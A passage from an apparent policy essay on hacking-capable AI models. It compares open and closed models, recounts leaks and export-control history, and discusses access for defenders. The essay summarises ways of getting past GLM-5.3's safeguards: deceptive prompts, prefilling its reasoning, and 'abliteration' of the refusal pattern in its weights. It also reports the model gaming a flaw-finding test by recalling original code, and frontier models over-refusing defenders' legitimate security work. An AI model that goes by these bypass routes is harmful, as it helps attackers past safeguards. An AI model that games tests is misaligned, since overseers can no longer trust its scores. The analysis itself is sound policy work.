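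AISI cautioned that its estimate was not a forecast of how soon open-weight models would repeat the unusual jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In July, joint tests by the British and American institutes suggested that this might take a while. The institutes tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

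| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in V8 exploited to run code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |

This is a large gap, particularly in writing exploits. The institutes called the results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting setup allowed them to run only a few tests. They had also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, while Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. The table therefore compares what the models can do, and an attacker who can't jailbreak a closed model may still get more help from Kimi K3.

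### GLM-5.3 and the end of Mythos's lead

UK AISI and CAISI last updated their assessment on August 12. Two days later, Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it withheld the parameters for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners early access.

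In *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, Zhipu says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that the company had trained the model on hacking tasks, so only the speed can have been a surprise. More importantly, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training. A competitor may therefore be able to catch up in hacking without building a larger model.

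In the Chrome test described earlier, GLM-5.3 came so close to Mythos Preview that the difference could be due to chance. Tom's Hardware reports that on Anthropic's harder benchmark, in which a model has to take control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of tasks, Mythos at 6%, and Kimi K3 at none.

People working with the model got further. Kumari (2026) describes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* how Anthropic's researchers and GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit. The exploit could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious web page. A smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention.

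Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and the parameters of GLM-5.3 were due on August 28, so the restriction on Mythos gave defenders less than five months to prepare for this kind of exploit writing. That time could help an organisation a lot if it installs fixes within weeks, but hardly at all if it takes a year.

Independent tests partly support Anthropic's warning. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports the US estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. It also reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tasks. GLM-5.3 therefore seems close to last spring's best model at writing exploits, but well behind the autumn's best at carrying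 out a whole attack.

Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds a reason to distrust some of the model's scores. In another Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, it had recalled the original code, which can reveal the changes. Such recall doesn't help find a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models recall code in this way too, so memorisation probably distorts the absolute scores more than the comparison between models.

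The bigger difference is in safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of these techniques worked on Anthropic's protected models. A deceptive prompt worked 64% of the time, and writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time.

Someone who has the parameters can also use "abliteration". They compare the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it accepts, find the pattern associated with refusing, and edit the parameters to suppress it. After Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work.

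Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu AI added several protections, including screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work. The company can enforce these only on its own servers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* therefore describes its guardrails as temporary, unlike the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable security models.

Tom's Hardware objects that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. This would stop a teenager with a laptop, but probably not an organised gang. The model's 320 billion parameters take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits on a single server with eight data-centre graphics cards. Many companies rent such servers by the hour.

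Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private use is what criminals need, because they could direct teams of agents through a break-in without any AI company watching. Anthropic discovered the campaigns described earlier because the hackers were using its servers. It couldn't have seen those campaigns if the hackers had run GLM-5.3 on their own servers.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model by October 6, five or six weeks after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of reports does make an immediate wave of attacks less likely, but the period is short, and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

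### Leaks

A restriction can also fail because an insider is careless. Just Security reports that at least one group used Mythos Preview without permission by gaining access through one of Anthropic's vendors. The vendor didn't need to be malicious, or one of Anthropic's chosen partner organisations.

The more organisations have access, the more likely a leak becomes. If each of 50 organisations had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. With 120 organisations it would be 70%. The Trump administration reportedly opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations to Glasswing, and this calculation is the best argument for its position, though those organisations also have software to protect.

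After a leak like this, Anthropic can at least close the account once it notices the intruder, and it keeps a record of what the intruder asked for. It could do neither if someone stole the parameters.

### Encryption and intrusion software

The United States has tried to control the export of security software before. In the early 1990s, it classed strong encryption as a munition, so American companies sold weakened versions abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread around the world. The government investigated him for three years but brought no charges. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

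The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000, but the weakened encryption remained in old code. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using it, and then break it within hours. The restrictions were meant to keep foreigners' communications readable, and they were still making Americans less secure 15 years later.

Encryption was nearly impossible to contain because the mathematics was public and the product was a file that anyone could copy. Restrictions on a hosted model such as Fable 5 are much easier to enforce, because customers never receive the model's parameters and Anthropic can inspect each request, refuse it, or cut off the customer. But hosted access is harder to restrict legally, because export law fits the parameters best, as Rozenshtein explains. The Biden administration briefly put some models' parameters on the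 export control list, but President Trump rescinded that rule after returning to office.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, as with the encryption software PGP. An American licence requirement also doesn't bind a Chinese developer.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to those controls, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, but the wording was so broad that security researchers feared they would need a licence to send a foreign colleague an exploit or explain a flaw to a foreign software company.

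After many objections, Commerce withdrew the proposal and the US government went back to negotiate. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, was one of the government's technical advisers. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to attacks. The American rule took effect in 2022, with a broad exception for ordinary security work.

The Wassenaar drafters described a technique, and defenders use the same techniques as attackers. Fable 5's high-risk category has the same problem. A company that hosts a model can at least check who the customer is and watch what they do, which is impossible with an export form. The company also has to work faster than the Wassenaar members, who took four years to correct their wording, because an open-weight model came close to Mythos in less than five months.

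### Defenders who can't get in

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across frontier models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2's stricter safeguards may hinder security testing and vulnerability research. The developers respond that defenders should apply for vetted access, and OpenAI is working to extend Daybreak.

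This is a reasonable answer for a large security company. SpecterOps, which had early access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, told OpenAI that in under a day the model finished work that earlier models hadn't solved in weeks. That is a customer's comment in a product announcement, but if it is roughly true, defenders without access lose a great deal.

Some restrictions affect security work on the most important systems. Fable 5's high-risk category includes security tests of industrial controls, telephone networks and payment systems. Yet when the industrial security company Dragos tested an OpenAI model on a mock power plant, the model found two zero-days in software that engineers use to manage protective equipment. A small water utility is unlikely to have a security team that can apply for a scheme like Daybreak, let alone run such a test.

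Zhipu AI made a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that advanced tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not just to a few companies chosen by closed-model developers. Zhipu was advertising its product, but the complaint is fair, because selective access schemes can easily miss volunteers like those who maintain Log4j.

Maintainers benefit when Glasswing partners find flaws in their code. But a maintainer who receives fifty reports and has no access to the model has to handle the extra work without its help. Model developers could give maintainers of widely used components priority for access, including those who work alone. OpenAI already gives access to approved individuals as well as organisations. Identity checks would still put off volunteers who prefer to stay anonymous, and what thousands of individuals pay as customers wouldn't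 cover the cost of checking them.

### Allies, rivals and who decides

Glasswing's first partners were mostly American. Just Security reports that European allies felt sidelined and asked why a private American company was making decisions so important to their security. Europeans still get some of the benefit, because a fix to Windows or Chrome protects users everywhere. But flaws in software that only Europeans use, such as a national tax system, won't be found this way unless someone with access to the model examines it.

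The June directive then cut off foreign customers overnight, along with American ones. According to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*, the shutdown raised doubts about the reliability of American AI and gave Chinese companies an opening. A business that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers doesn't have to worry that the Commerce Department will cut off its access. Each sudden shutdown therefore makes open-weight models more attractive, and nobody can restrict those models after their release.

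An emergency that leaves no time for notice could justify a fast shutdown, but the procedure should still be predictable. Officials could agree in advance with allies on what would trigger a shutdown, how long it could last without review, and which hospitals and utilities would keep their access.

Restrictions also give a few companies power over their competitors and customers. CrowdStrike, a security company, was a founding partner of Glasswing, so it could use Mythos Preview months before rivals that weren't included. Anthropic decides who may join, and the White House apparently has some influence over how many. An organisation that either of them dislikes has no obvious way to appeal. Just Security concludes that the scheme leaves too much to individual companies' judgement.

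Vetting probably can't avoid favouritism completely, because somebody has to choose who gets access. But the developers could make favouritism easier to spot by publishing their criteria, giving reasons for refusals and letting an outside body hear appeals. This would cost little compared with $100 million in credits.

### Restricting users or systems instead

As described earlier, sceptics of model restrictions got a tiny model to find planted flaws by giving it tools they had tuned to those flaws. If tools contribute as much in other cases, restricting one model may not address the danger. A regulator could instead set rules for the whole system, covering which networks an agent may reach, which passwords it holds and which actions need a person's approval. OpenAI already recommends precautions like these to Daybreak customers.

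Such rules would help most against accidents, where an honest operator's agent attacks the wrong target, and would do little against criminals, who build their own systems and ignore the rules.

Checking users is more promising against misuse, because breaking into a network is legal only for people who have permission. It also spares honest customers many of the refusals that a wide safety margin causes. GTG-1002 got help from Claude partly by claiming to work for security firms, and an identity check would have made that lie harder to tell. A spy agency can set up a real company with real employees, though, and a criminal can take over an approved customer's computer after the customer has logged in. Developers therefore still need to monitor what approved users do, and they can do that only for models running on their own servers.
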